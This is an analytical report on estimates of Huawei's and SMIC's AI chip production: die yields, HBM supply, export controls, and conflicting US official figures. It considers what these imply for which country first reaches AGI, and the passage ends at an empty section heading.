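# Forecasts of China's AI chip production and what they imply for who reaches AGI first

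## How AI chips are made and how a country's output is counted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Nobody knows how much compute (calculation for training and running AI models) a developer would need to build it. If it takes a very large amount, a country's supply of AI chips may limit how soon its developers can build AGI.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. A country that doubled its chip output each year would fall behind that pace unless its developers put a growing share of the chips into a single run. China makes AI chips, most of them designed by the electronics company Huawei, but American and allied export controls restrict the machines, memory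 and foreign factories it can use. Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four, in good part because they count different things.

### What is inside an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that a data centre installs. An AI chip is a package containing one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and usually several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's data and supply it to the logic dies. Each HBM stack is made of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers.

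The connection between logic and memory matters as much as either part. Logic dies and HBM usually sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, according to the research group Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, the leading American designer. Thousands of short connections between them carry far more data per second than a circuit board could. Joining these pieces is called advanced packaging.

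A single logic die can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. According to Epoch AI, Huawei made the dies smaller because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, and it expected to depend more on a Chinese factory with a less mature process.

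Huawei also sells the 950 in two versions that differ in memory. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second between memory and logic. The 950PR moves 1.6, probably because Huawei built it around a cheaper, slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. A model answers a question in two stages, and the slower version is still useful for the first. In that stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and rereads its parameters from memory each time, so memory speed limits how fast it runs.

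Nvidia and Huawei design chips and rely mainly on other companies to make them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names the few firms that supply American designers. The names of the Chinese firms in the table below come from Epoch AI's comparison and from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

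| Part | Nvidia's suppliers | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC; Huawei is building factories of its own |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

The right-hand column describes what China has at home, but its chips can contain parts made elsewhere. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix.

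### Process nodes and lithography

A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named by a number of nanometres. A smaller number generally means that the factory packs transistors more densely, so the same area of silicon can do more computation. The names are imprecise, however. Epoch AI calls SMIC's N+3 process a 7 nm node and elsewhere groups it with "5–7 nm" processes, while TrendForce (2025), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, likened its claimed density to that of TSMC's 6 nm process. Transistor density is a safer basis for comparison. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million.

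Factories print these transistors layer by layer using lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm and print features as small as 38 nm, according to *Light and lasers*, an explainer by ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, and only ASML makes them.

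A factory without EUV can go below 38 nm by multi-patterning, which splits the pattern for one layer over several exposures, each of which has to line up with the ones before it. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains that EUV avoids most of these extra steps and the alignment errors that build up over them. SMIC has no EUV machines, so its most advanced chips take longer to make, cost more and are more often defective.

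SMIC has got further with DUV than one might expect from the wavelengths alone. Patel and colleagues judge that an older ASML model that China may still buy is "perfectly capable" of making 7 nm logic, and can probably go beyond that if somebody pays for the waste. Epoch AI expects SMIC's chips to get no denser than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade. According to the encyclopedia entry *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype of a Chinese EUV machine was complete in Shenzhen and that its backers expected working chips between 2028 and 2030. Volume production would come well after the first working chips, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will arrive before 2030.

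### From wafers to compute

Almost every estimate of Chinese output rests on the same arithmetic, even when the author starts from a different end of it:

> Packages the logic supply allows = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package
>
> Packages the memory supply allows = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package
>
> Finished chips = the smaller of those two numbers × packaging yield
>
> Compute = finished chips × performance per chip

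Yield is the share of dies, or of packages, that work. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers with room for 80 dies on each, and half the dies work. That gives 40,000 good dies, enough for 20,000 packages with two dies each. If each package needs eight HBM stacks and the packaging plant has only 80,000 stacks, it can assemble 10,000 packages. If one assembly in ten fails, 9,000 reach customers. The other 20,000 good dies go into storage, and doubling the number of wafers would only increase the number of stored dies.

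Patel and colleagues expected a shortage of HBM to limit Huawei to 805,000 chips in 2025, counting both the 910C and the older, single-die 910B. They estimated that SMIC would make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, and Huawei also had dies from TSMC. China had by then acquired about 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Each 910C uses eight, so those stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs across all the years in which Huawei used them.

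Epoch AI uses the formula in reverse for American designers, whose sales are easier to observe. It divides the number of chips sold by dies per wafer and by both yields to find how many wafers each designer used. Packaging yield also affects the memory calculation, because when an assembly fails, the manufacturer usually loses the HBM along with the logic.

Assumptions about timing can change an annual total more than any of these terms. A forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM "in 2026" could describe the whole year or only December. Epoch AI treats such figures as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of how many chips Huawei can make in 2026 with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

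### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much for a simple count to mean a great deal, so analysts convert them into a common unit. The H100-equivalent expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. (Eight-bit numbers are imprecise but quick to process, and developers now use them widely for both training and running models.)

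Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, made up of 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs. Both versions of the 950 use the same logic dies and perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as roughly half an H100. The 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead, which are about 780 trillion operations per second for the 910C and 989 trillion for the H100.

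| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1,070,000 | 0.505 | about 540,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | about 340,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 on average | about 880,000 |

Huawei's newer chip provides less compute than its older one, so the rise in the number of chips overstates the rise in compute. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's output nearly doubles from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but grows by only about two-thirds in H100-equivalents, from 530,000 to 880,000.

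Published speeds for the 910C range from about 750 to 800 trillion operations per second, which changes the total by only about 20,000. The gap between specified and actual performance is a more serious problem. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, while its specifications imply nearly 80%. Huawei's programming software is also much less mature than Nvidia's, and programmers get less of the advertised speed out of the chip. The unit also doesn't account for memory. Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which count the same as 950DTs although they move data less than half as fast.

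### Why published counts disagree

Two careful analysts can look at the same factories and publish very different numbers. These are the choices that most often separate them.

- Dies or packages. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025; Epoch AI counts 3 million, because Huang was counting the two dies in each package separately. The same trap awaits readers of Chinese figures. TSMC made 2.9 million dies that ended up with Huawei, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* works out that these were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, or 1.85 million chips.

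- Capacity or shipments. What SMIC could make, what it did make and what Huawei shipped are three separate quantities, and they drift apart whenever memory is short. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished Huawei chips in 2025. In the September 2025 report by Patel and colleagues the forecast for that year is 805,000, and 250,000 to 300,000 is the number of 910Cs that Chinese-made HBM could support in 2026.

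- Chinese chips or Chinese-made chips. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Ascends for 2025 is far below most others. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips with no foreign dies or memory in them.

- Huawei or all Chinese designers. Cambricon, a smaller Beijing company, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. At Epoch AI's rate of 0.26 H100-equivalents each, that adds only about 5% to Huawei's total, but Cambricon's reported target for 2026 is 500,000 chips.

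- Nvidia or all American designers. Leaving out the rest flatters China. McGuire calculates that the AI chips Google designed for 2025 carried about a third as much compute as all of Nvidia's, whereas even 300,000 Cambricon chips would have come to 12% of Huawei's on a generous estimate.

- A year's production or the installed stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's accumulated stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a share of the stock and a share of this year's output can look nothing alike. China's stock also includes foreign chips, which no figure for domestic production captures. And a chip that a customer has received may wait months before it runs in a data centre.

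- Peak speed or memory bandwidth. Huawei does better on bandwidth. If it had only Chinese HBM to work with in 2026, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large measured by peak speed and 71 times as large measured by bandwidth. Neither number is wrong. Peak speed says more about training, and bandwidth often says more about running models for users.

Mixing these choices in a comparison can mislead badly. Comparing Huawei's die capacity with Nvidia's package shipments, for example, would at least double Huawei's apparent position, even if both figures were accurate.

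### Export controls from 2019 to 2024

Decisions by foreign governments have largely shaped the Chinese side of the formula. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld permission for ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and ASML still isn't allowed to sell one there. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List the same year and added SMIC in 2020. A company needs an American licence to export controlled goods to any firm on that list.

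A May 2020 rule extended American export controls to any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). TSMC was one such firm, and it stopped making Huawei's first Ascend chip.

In October 2022 the United States extended its export controls from particular companies to all of China. It banned exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and restricted exports of equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from supporting certain chip production in Chinese factories. Other countries supply much of that equipment, so the United States needed them to impose similar controls. Caixin Global's *Export restriction timeline* (2025) records that Japan and the Netherlands joined the effort in January 2023, but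 Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect only in July and the Dutch licensing requirement in September. Patel and colleagues consider such delays a serious weakness because Chinese firms can use them to order years' worth of machines.

Nvidia had meanwhile designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell just under the 2022 limits. New rules in October 2023 restricted these chips too, by adding limits on a chip's total processing performance and its performance for a given area of silicon. The rules also covered Chinese firms that design chips with American software, which observers took as an attempt to stop those firms from sending designs to factories abroad. Huawei still obtained the 2.9 million TSMC dies by buying them through intermediaries, in breach of the controls.

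Controls on memory came last, on 2 December 2024, when the Commerce Department announced restrictions on HBM exports to all of China. It also restricted advanced packaging equipment and added 140 Chinese entities to its Entity List, though not CXMT, China's main hope for producing its own HBM. Firms had until 31 December to comply fully. Reports of the rule had circulated for months, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the weeks between announcement and enforcement, more than half of the 13 million foreign stacks China obtained. Huawei built most of its 2025 chips from this stockpile and was still drawing on it in 2026, so its output in those years partly reflects how much HBM China bought before the controls took effect.

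### What "reaching AGI first" means

Forecasters count a country as first to reach AGI when a developer based there builds a system that meets their definition before any developer based in a rival country does. Some require a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, while others accept one that passes a fixed set of tests or can carry out AI research unaided. An easier threshold brings the forecast date forward. Forecasters may also date the event from when a developer has the system in its laboratory or from when the public learns of it. They usually count a developer as first whether it finishes a month ahead or five years ahead.

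A country's chip output affects who reaches AGI first only through how much computing power a single developer can gather. Chinese developers can also train on foreign chips, but they split the domestic supply among many companies. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) calculated that the 400,000 Ascend chips Huawei was then aiming to make in 2025 could in theory perform about 10²⁸ operations in a year. They thought this was probably still not enough to train a leading model, because dozens of developers were sharing the chips, much of the compute went to serving users, and large clusters of Huawei chips had historically run well below their peak speed.

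## What US officials have told Congress about Huawei's output

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler told a House subcommittee that the US government put Huawei's 2025 capacity for Ascend AI chips "at or below 200,000". Kessler is the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of export controls. He expected most or all of those chips to go to companies in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was "catching up quickly".

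About a week earlier, Kessler's superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had used the same number for a broader category of chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) reports that Lutnick estimated China could make about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those in AI training or smartphones. The figure can't be right if it includes phone chips, because SMIC gives much more of its advanced capacity to phone processors than to Ascends. At the June hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler whether 200,000 was the government's formal projection, and whether it covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler's answer was about Huawei's Ascends.

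Press accounts of the hearing don't explain how the number was calculated. They give no wafer count or yield, and they don't say whether BIS included dies from TSMC or memory from South Korea. Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, the fullest account, reports that Representative Ami Bera called the figure "surprisingly small" and asked how China was closing the gap. Kessler replied by describing the American policy of selling American chips around the world and keeping American technology out of Huawei's chips.

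Officials may well know things that outside analysts don't. BIS decides on export licences and investigates supply chains, so it can see documents from toolmakers and chip factories, and intelligence agencies may tell it more. But nothing public shows that the 200,000 figure came from intelligence. Kessler also had a policy to defend, and he was at the hearing to argue for a BIS budget of $303 million, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A low estimate suggested that the controls were working, and the warning about China catching up suggested that BIS needed more money to enforce them. Both statements could be true, but Kessler's stake in them is a reason to ask how the estimate was made.

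### Comparing 200,000 with what Huawei shipped

Independent estimates for 2025 were much higher. In May an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho predicted that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascend 910-series chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000. In September Patel and colleagues, whose own forecast was 805,000, called the official number "significantly off the mark". They also estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024. If they were right, Kessler's forecast implied that output would fall by at least 60% in 2025, although he also warned that China was catching up.

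In 2026, the market research firm IDC reported that Huawei had shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is within 1% of the forecast by Patel and colleagues and four times Kessler's maximum.

One estimate falls between these and Kessler's. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025.

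| What the estimate covers in 2025 | Chips | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend production capacity (Kessler) | 200,000 at most | Zafar |
| 910C only (Bloomberg's sources) | about 300,000 | IEEE ComSoc |
| 910C only | 653,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| Ascend 910 series (Mizuho) | 700,000 | TechNode |
| 910B and 910C | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| Huawei AI chips shipped (IDC) | about 812,000 | The Decoder |
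| Chips that SMIC's dies would be enough for | almost 1.5 million | Patel and colleagues |

Kessler may have meant only chips that China could make without foreign parts, as Epoch AI has suggested. Excluding TSMC's dies probably wouldn't bring the total down to 200,000, since SMIC's own dies would have been enough for several times that many chips. But SMIC was still expanding, so many of those dies would have come too late for chips finished in 2025. Patel and colleagues say Huawei's output would have been much lower without the dies from TSMC.

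Excluding chips with foreign memory makes a much bigger difference. CXMT had shipped very little HBM by September 2025, and even the output that Patel and colleagues expected from it in 2026 would supply at most 300,000 910Cs. On that basis, "at or below 200,000" was correct for 2025, and perhaps generous. But the accounts of the hearing don't mention Kessler stating any such condition, and his listeners had no reason to assume one. Chips with Korean memory train models just as well as chips with Chinese memory, so this count would have left out most of the compute that Huawei was supplying.

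Another possible explanation is that Kessler was counting only the 910C, then Huawei's best chip, but this has little support in the record because he spoke of Ascend chips in general. If he did mean only the 910C, the true number was about 1.5 times his maximum according to Bloomberg's sources, and more than three times according to Patel and colleagues. The smaller error would be forgivable for a forecast made in June, especially as Huawei struggled to get its chips to customers for much of the year.

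The 200,000 figure was wrong as a forecast of how many Ascend chips Huawei would ship. It is defensible only as an estimate of how many China could build entirely from its own parts, and no public account shows that BIS meant it that way.

### "A few million" and the H200 decision

Six months later officials in the same administration reportedly reached a different conclusion. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. According to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), he had concluded that the sale carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from letting China buy no American AI chips to letting it buy enough to overwhelm Huawei. Bloomberg attributed this account to one unnamed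 person familiar with the deliberations.

That person said officials had focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. The officials also concluded that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Bloomberg reported that this gave the decision "a sense of urgency".

The case for selling H200s depended on both findings, that Huawei's system was good and that Huawei could make it in large numbers. A good system matters little to Chinese developers if few are made. If Huawei could make millions of 910Cs, H200 sales would add less to the compute China was about to have anyway, and they might take customers from Huawei. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200,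 Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). If officials had still believed that Huawei could make only about 200,000 chips a year, they would have had to treat almost every H200 as extra compute for China.

Huawei would have had to increase its output at least tenfold in a year to get from Kessler's estimate to "a few million". Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compared the official assessment with Huawei's reported plan to make 600,000 chips in 2026.

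Officials may have been counting only logic dies. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every logic die, but only a small fraction of that with Chinese memory. "Capable of producing a few million" is plausible if it describes only what SMIC's factories can make, though no official has explained it that way.

Estimates from 2026 put Huawei's output well below the official figure. In April, DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* predicted that all Chinese companies together would ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, with Huawei supplying more than half. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends, of which only 430,000 are 910Cs. Patel and colleagues appear to have estimated too low when they wrote that Huawei could not reach even 1 million without more foreign HBM. The 950PR's cheaper memory may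 explain much of the difference.

### The Select Committee chairman's objections

Congress learned of the December assessment from the press. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, quoted the Bloomberg report in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December 2025 and gave his reasons for doubting it.

Moolenaar accepted that one CloudMatrix 384 outperforms one NVL72, but pointed out that it needs more than five times as many chips. It also uses nearly four times as much power, according to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*. Moolenaar didn't press this point, and quoted SemiAnalysis's judgement that China is short of silicon, not electricity. His main complaint was that comparing single systems leaves out "aggregate compute", the total computing power a country has available. He was surely right, because the comparison with the NVL72 would be the same whether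 Huawei made 600,000 910Cs, as it reportedly plans, or 3 million, though the first number would fill about 1,560 CloudMatrix systems and the second about 7,800. Moolenaar put the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75%.

Moolenaar also argued that the 910C was poor evidence of what China could manufacture, because the teardown had found foreign logic dies and memory inside it. The Commerce Department had acted against the TSMC shipments, so Huawei would have to rely on domestic production, and he thought it "far from clear" that China could make the 910C "at scale, or even at all".

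The last part goes too far. SemiAnalysis, which he cites elsewhere in the letter, expected SMIC to make plenty of logic dies for the 910C. Memory was a stronger reason for doubt, but he gave it only a sentence. He also relied on an article from an investment website when he called Huawei's plans for a less capable successor, the 910D, a "tacit admission" that Chinese factories could not match the 910C.

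Moolenaar did not mention Kessler's figure of 200,000, although it came from the department he was writing to and contradicted "a few million" more directly than anything in his letter. He asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence and analysis behind the H200 decision.

### The official record in 2026

In 2026, members of Congress mostly had to get production figures from Huawei or outside analysts. In April, *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* cited Huawei's announcement that it would make 750,000 950PR chips, and called that less than a week of American output after adjusting for quality. The claim holds even for Nvidia alone, since those chips equal about 380,000 H100s and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 440,000 H100-equivalents a week in 2026. In June, Feith (2026), an outside witness, gave the Senate Banking Committee a think tank's estimates.

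Kessler returned to the House on 14 July for a hearing with "the AI Arms Race" in its title. His written statement, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, has no estimate of Huawei's output. He wrote about enforcement, asking Congress to raise its budget from $122 million to $301 million and reporting that penalties had grown from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

The questions that followed do not seem to have produced a number either. Legis1 and Govly's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) both summarise the session, including the discussion of H200 licences, enforcement gaps and the lack of new additions to the Entity List, but neither mentions a production estimate. According to TaiwanPlus' *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*, Representative Young Kim described how Chinese firms hide behind front companies to have TSMC make chips for them, and she cited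 Huawei's case. This practice is what makes the 2025 figure so hard to interpret.

The Senate Banking Committee planned to question Lutnick and Kessler together in early December, according to VOA Chinese (2026). Lutnick agreed to appear on 10 December and then withdrew. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to testify, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The committee held a hearing on export controls on 3 December, but its *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* lists Nvidia's Jensen Huang as the only witness.

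On the same day, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick would testify on 17 December, but did not mention Kessler. Senators could ask Lutnick for a 2026 estimate, and they would learn more if they also asked whether the 200,000 figure for 2025 included chips with TSMC dies or Korean memory.

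## SMIC's capacity and yields for Ascend logic dies

SMIC publishes its total capacity but not how much of it can make 7 nm chips, so outsiders have to estimate how many Ascend logic dies it could supply. They usually begin with equipment, because toolmakers report their sales by country and a factory can process only as many wafers as its lithography machines can expose. Construction sites show where the machines may go and when. In teardowns, engineers open a finished chip and measure its parts under a microscope to identify the process and the size of each die. Chipmakers rarely disclose yield, so analysts mostly have to assume it.

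SMIC's equipment purchases are an unreliable guide to its 7 nm capacity, because a machine that can make 7 nm chips can also make less advanced ones, and a machine that SMIC has paid for may not be running yet. SMIC's capital spending rose 10.5% to $8.1 billion in 2025, but Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand* reports that equipment the company already had might not become full production capacity in 2026.

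### Estimates of SMIC's capacity

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Later reports give both higher and lower figures. FinancialContent, as quoted by the quotation aggregator Improve the News, put capacity at 60,000 in late 2025 and expected it to double by the end of 2026. But according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), Nikkei's sources said in February that the whole country produced fewer than 20,000 such wafers and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

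Nikkei's sources gave output, while Patel and colleagues gave capacity, but unused capacity can't explain the whole difference of more than 25,000 wafers a month. SMIC ran its factories at 95.7% of capacity in the last quarter of 2025. The remaining 4.3% is equivalent to only about 20,000 of the 12-inch wafers that advanced chips use a month, which is less than the difference even if all of it were on SMIC's most advanced lines.

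SMIC's published totals allow a rough check of the growth forecasts. AnySilicon puts SMIC's capacity in the second quarter of 2026 at about 1.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or roughly 490,000 12-inch wafers. SMIC added capacity for about 8,000 12-inch wafers a month that quarter across all its processes, a pace of 32,000 a year. The increase of 15,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026 is believable, since it would take about half of that. TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. SMIC could do that from a base of 20,000 wafers a month, but from 45,000 it would need more than all the capacity it is adding at that pace.

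Some of Nikkei's sources also mentioned a target of 500,000 additional advanced wafers by 2030. That is more than SMIC's total current capacity across all processes, so it is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

### Why large dies yield so badly

A stray particle or a badly printed line can ruin a die, and a larger die has more room for one. Suppose defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square millimetre. Divide a die of area A into n tiny squares. Each square has a chance of about AD/n of containing a defect, so the chance that every square is clean is (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller, this approaches a simple formula:

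> yield = e^(−A × D)

Doubling the area of a die squares its yield, so a process that yields 50% on one die yields 25% on a die twice as large.

Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70% of these dies work, the wafer has about one defect for every 384 mm², and only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The same defect density gives the following results for Ascend dies. The number of sites excludes partial dies at the wafer's edge.

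| Die | Area | Yield | Sites per wafer | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% | 459 | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | about 14 |
| A very large die | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | about 8 |

The Ascend 950 and Ascend 910C each use two dies, so a wafer would provide enough for about 25 Ascend 950s or 7 Ascend 910Cs. The 950 is slower, but a wafer of 950 dies would still deliver more than twice as much compute as a wafer of 910C dies, so Huawei's decision to shrink the dies looks sensible.

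These yields are illustrative and rest on Epoch AI's assumption that 70% of the phone dies work. If 80% worked, the yield of the 910C's dies would rise from 18% to 34%, nearly doubling the number of chips from each wafer. The formula may also underestimate the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip.

There is little public reporting on SMIC's actual yields. The policy journal American Affairs describes them as often "low and inconsistent" when SMIC pushes its DUV machines to make Huawei's most advanced designs. *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a report reposted on SemiWiki, forecast a yield of around 30% for SMIC's 5 nm process, but the number is almost useless without a die size. A 30% yield on a 140 mm² phone processor would imply about 3% on a 400 mm² Ascend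 die, while a 30% yield on a 665 mm² die would mean SMIC is doing better than in Epoch AI's example.

SemiAnalysis seems to assume a higher yield than the illustration does. Patel and colleagues thought 5 million 910Cs were possible in 2026, given enough memory, and these would contain 10 million good dies. Tom's Hardware links a total of over 5 million to SMIC giving half its advanced capacity to Ascends at a yield below 50%. Half of 60,000 wafers a month could hold about 29 million 910C dies a year, so producing 10 million good ones would require a yield of about 35%.

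### How many wafers Huawei needs

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. At 14 good dies per wafer, that would take 15,000 wafers a month. At a yield of 35%, it would take about half as many. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones a year, and making 30 million Kirin processors a year for them would take another 8,000 wafers a month. Huawei's phones and Ascends together would therefore use between 15,000 and 23,000 wafers a month.

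That is much closer to Nikkei's figure than to 45,000. SMIC also makes chips for other designers, and the 45,000 estimate was for the end of the year, when capacity was highest. Even so, it is hard to find enough chips to account for 45,000 wafers a month.

Huawei needs fewer wafers for the chips it will probably finish in 2026. Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million Ascends, which would need 3 million logic dies. Even at the poor yields in the table, SMIC could make those dies from about 9,000 wafers a month, or 11,000 if one package in five fails during assembly. Phones need another 8,000, which brings the total to about 19,000 at most. That is within the lowest capacity estimate of 20,000, so Huawei has enough logic dies for that forecast, and memory is the more likely limit.

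Patel and colleagues say that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies "per month". They must have meant "per year", because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million 910C dies even if every die works. Tom's Hardware gives the figure as millions per year.

Other Chinese chip designers may be worse off than Huawei. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call limited manufacturing capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Patel and colleagues were writing about Ascends when they said SMIC was no longer the bottleneck. Both claims can be true, because Huawei can have enough wafers while smaller firms wait for theirs. Huawei could also run short of logic dies if it made many more chips like the 950PR, which use ordinary memory and so avoid the HBM shortage.

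### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's past shipments are a poor guide to what SMIC can make, because TSMC supplied so many of the dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei evaded export controls in 2024 by using Sophgo as a front to buy about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimated that this gave Huawei more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, or roughly $170 per die. In September 2025, they expected this "die bank" to run out within nine months.

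SMIC would have needed about 17,000 wafers a month for a year to make that many dies at the yield in the illustration. That is most of China's advanced output, according to Nikkei's figures.

On Patel and colleagues' shipment figures, the TSMC die bank alone could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, even if one package in five failed. Those roughly 1.3 million Ascends contained at most 2.2 million logic dies, since most of the 2024 chips were single-die 910Bs. Huawei also used SMIC's dies, but the shipments don't show how many SMIC made, or even set an upper limit, since SMIC's dies may be in storage waiting for memory.

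TechInsights, a chip-analysis firm, opened packages of the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and confirmed that they contained foreign dies and memory. This teardown can't show how many other 910Cs had the same parts, because Huawei may have used TSMC's dies in one batch and SMIC's in the next. The 950 should be a better test of Chinese manufacturing, since Epoch AI expects it to depend much more on SMIC.

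Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC still unknowingly makes networking chips and data-centre processors for Huawei, which orders them through shell companies. The processors would be made on a 5 nm process that SMIC can't match. This is their belief, not a documented case like the die bank. If they are right, SMIC has more capacity for Ascends than it would if it also had to make these chips.

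### How SMIC makes dense chips without EUV

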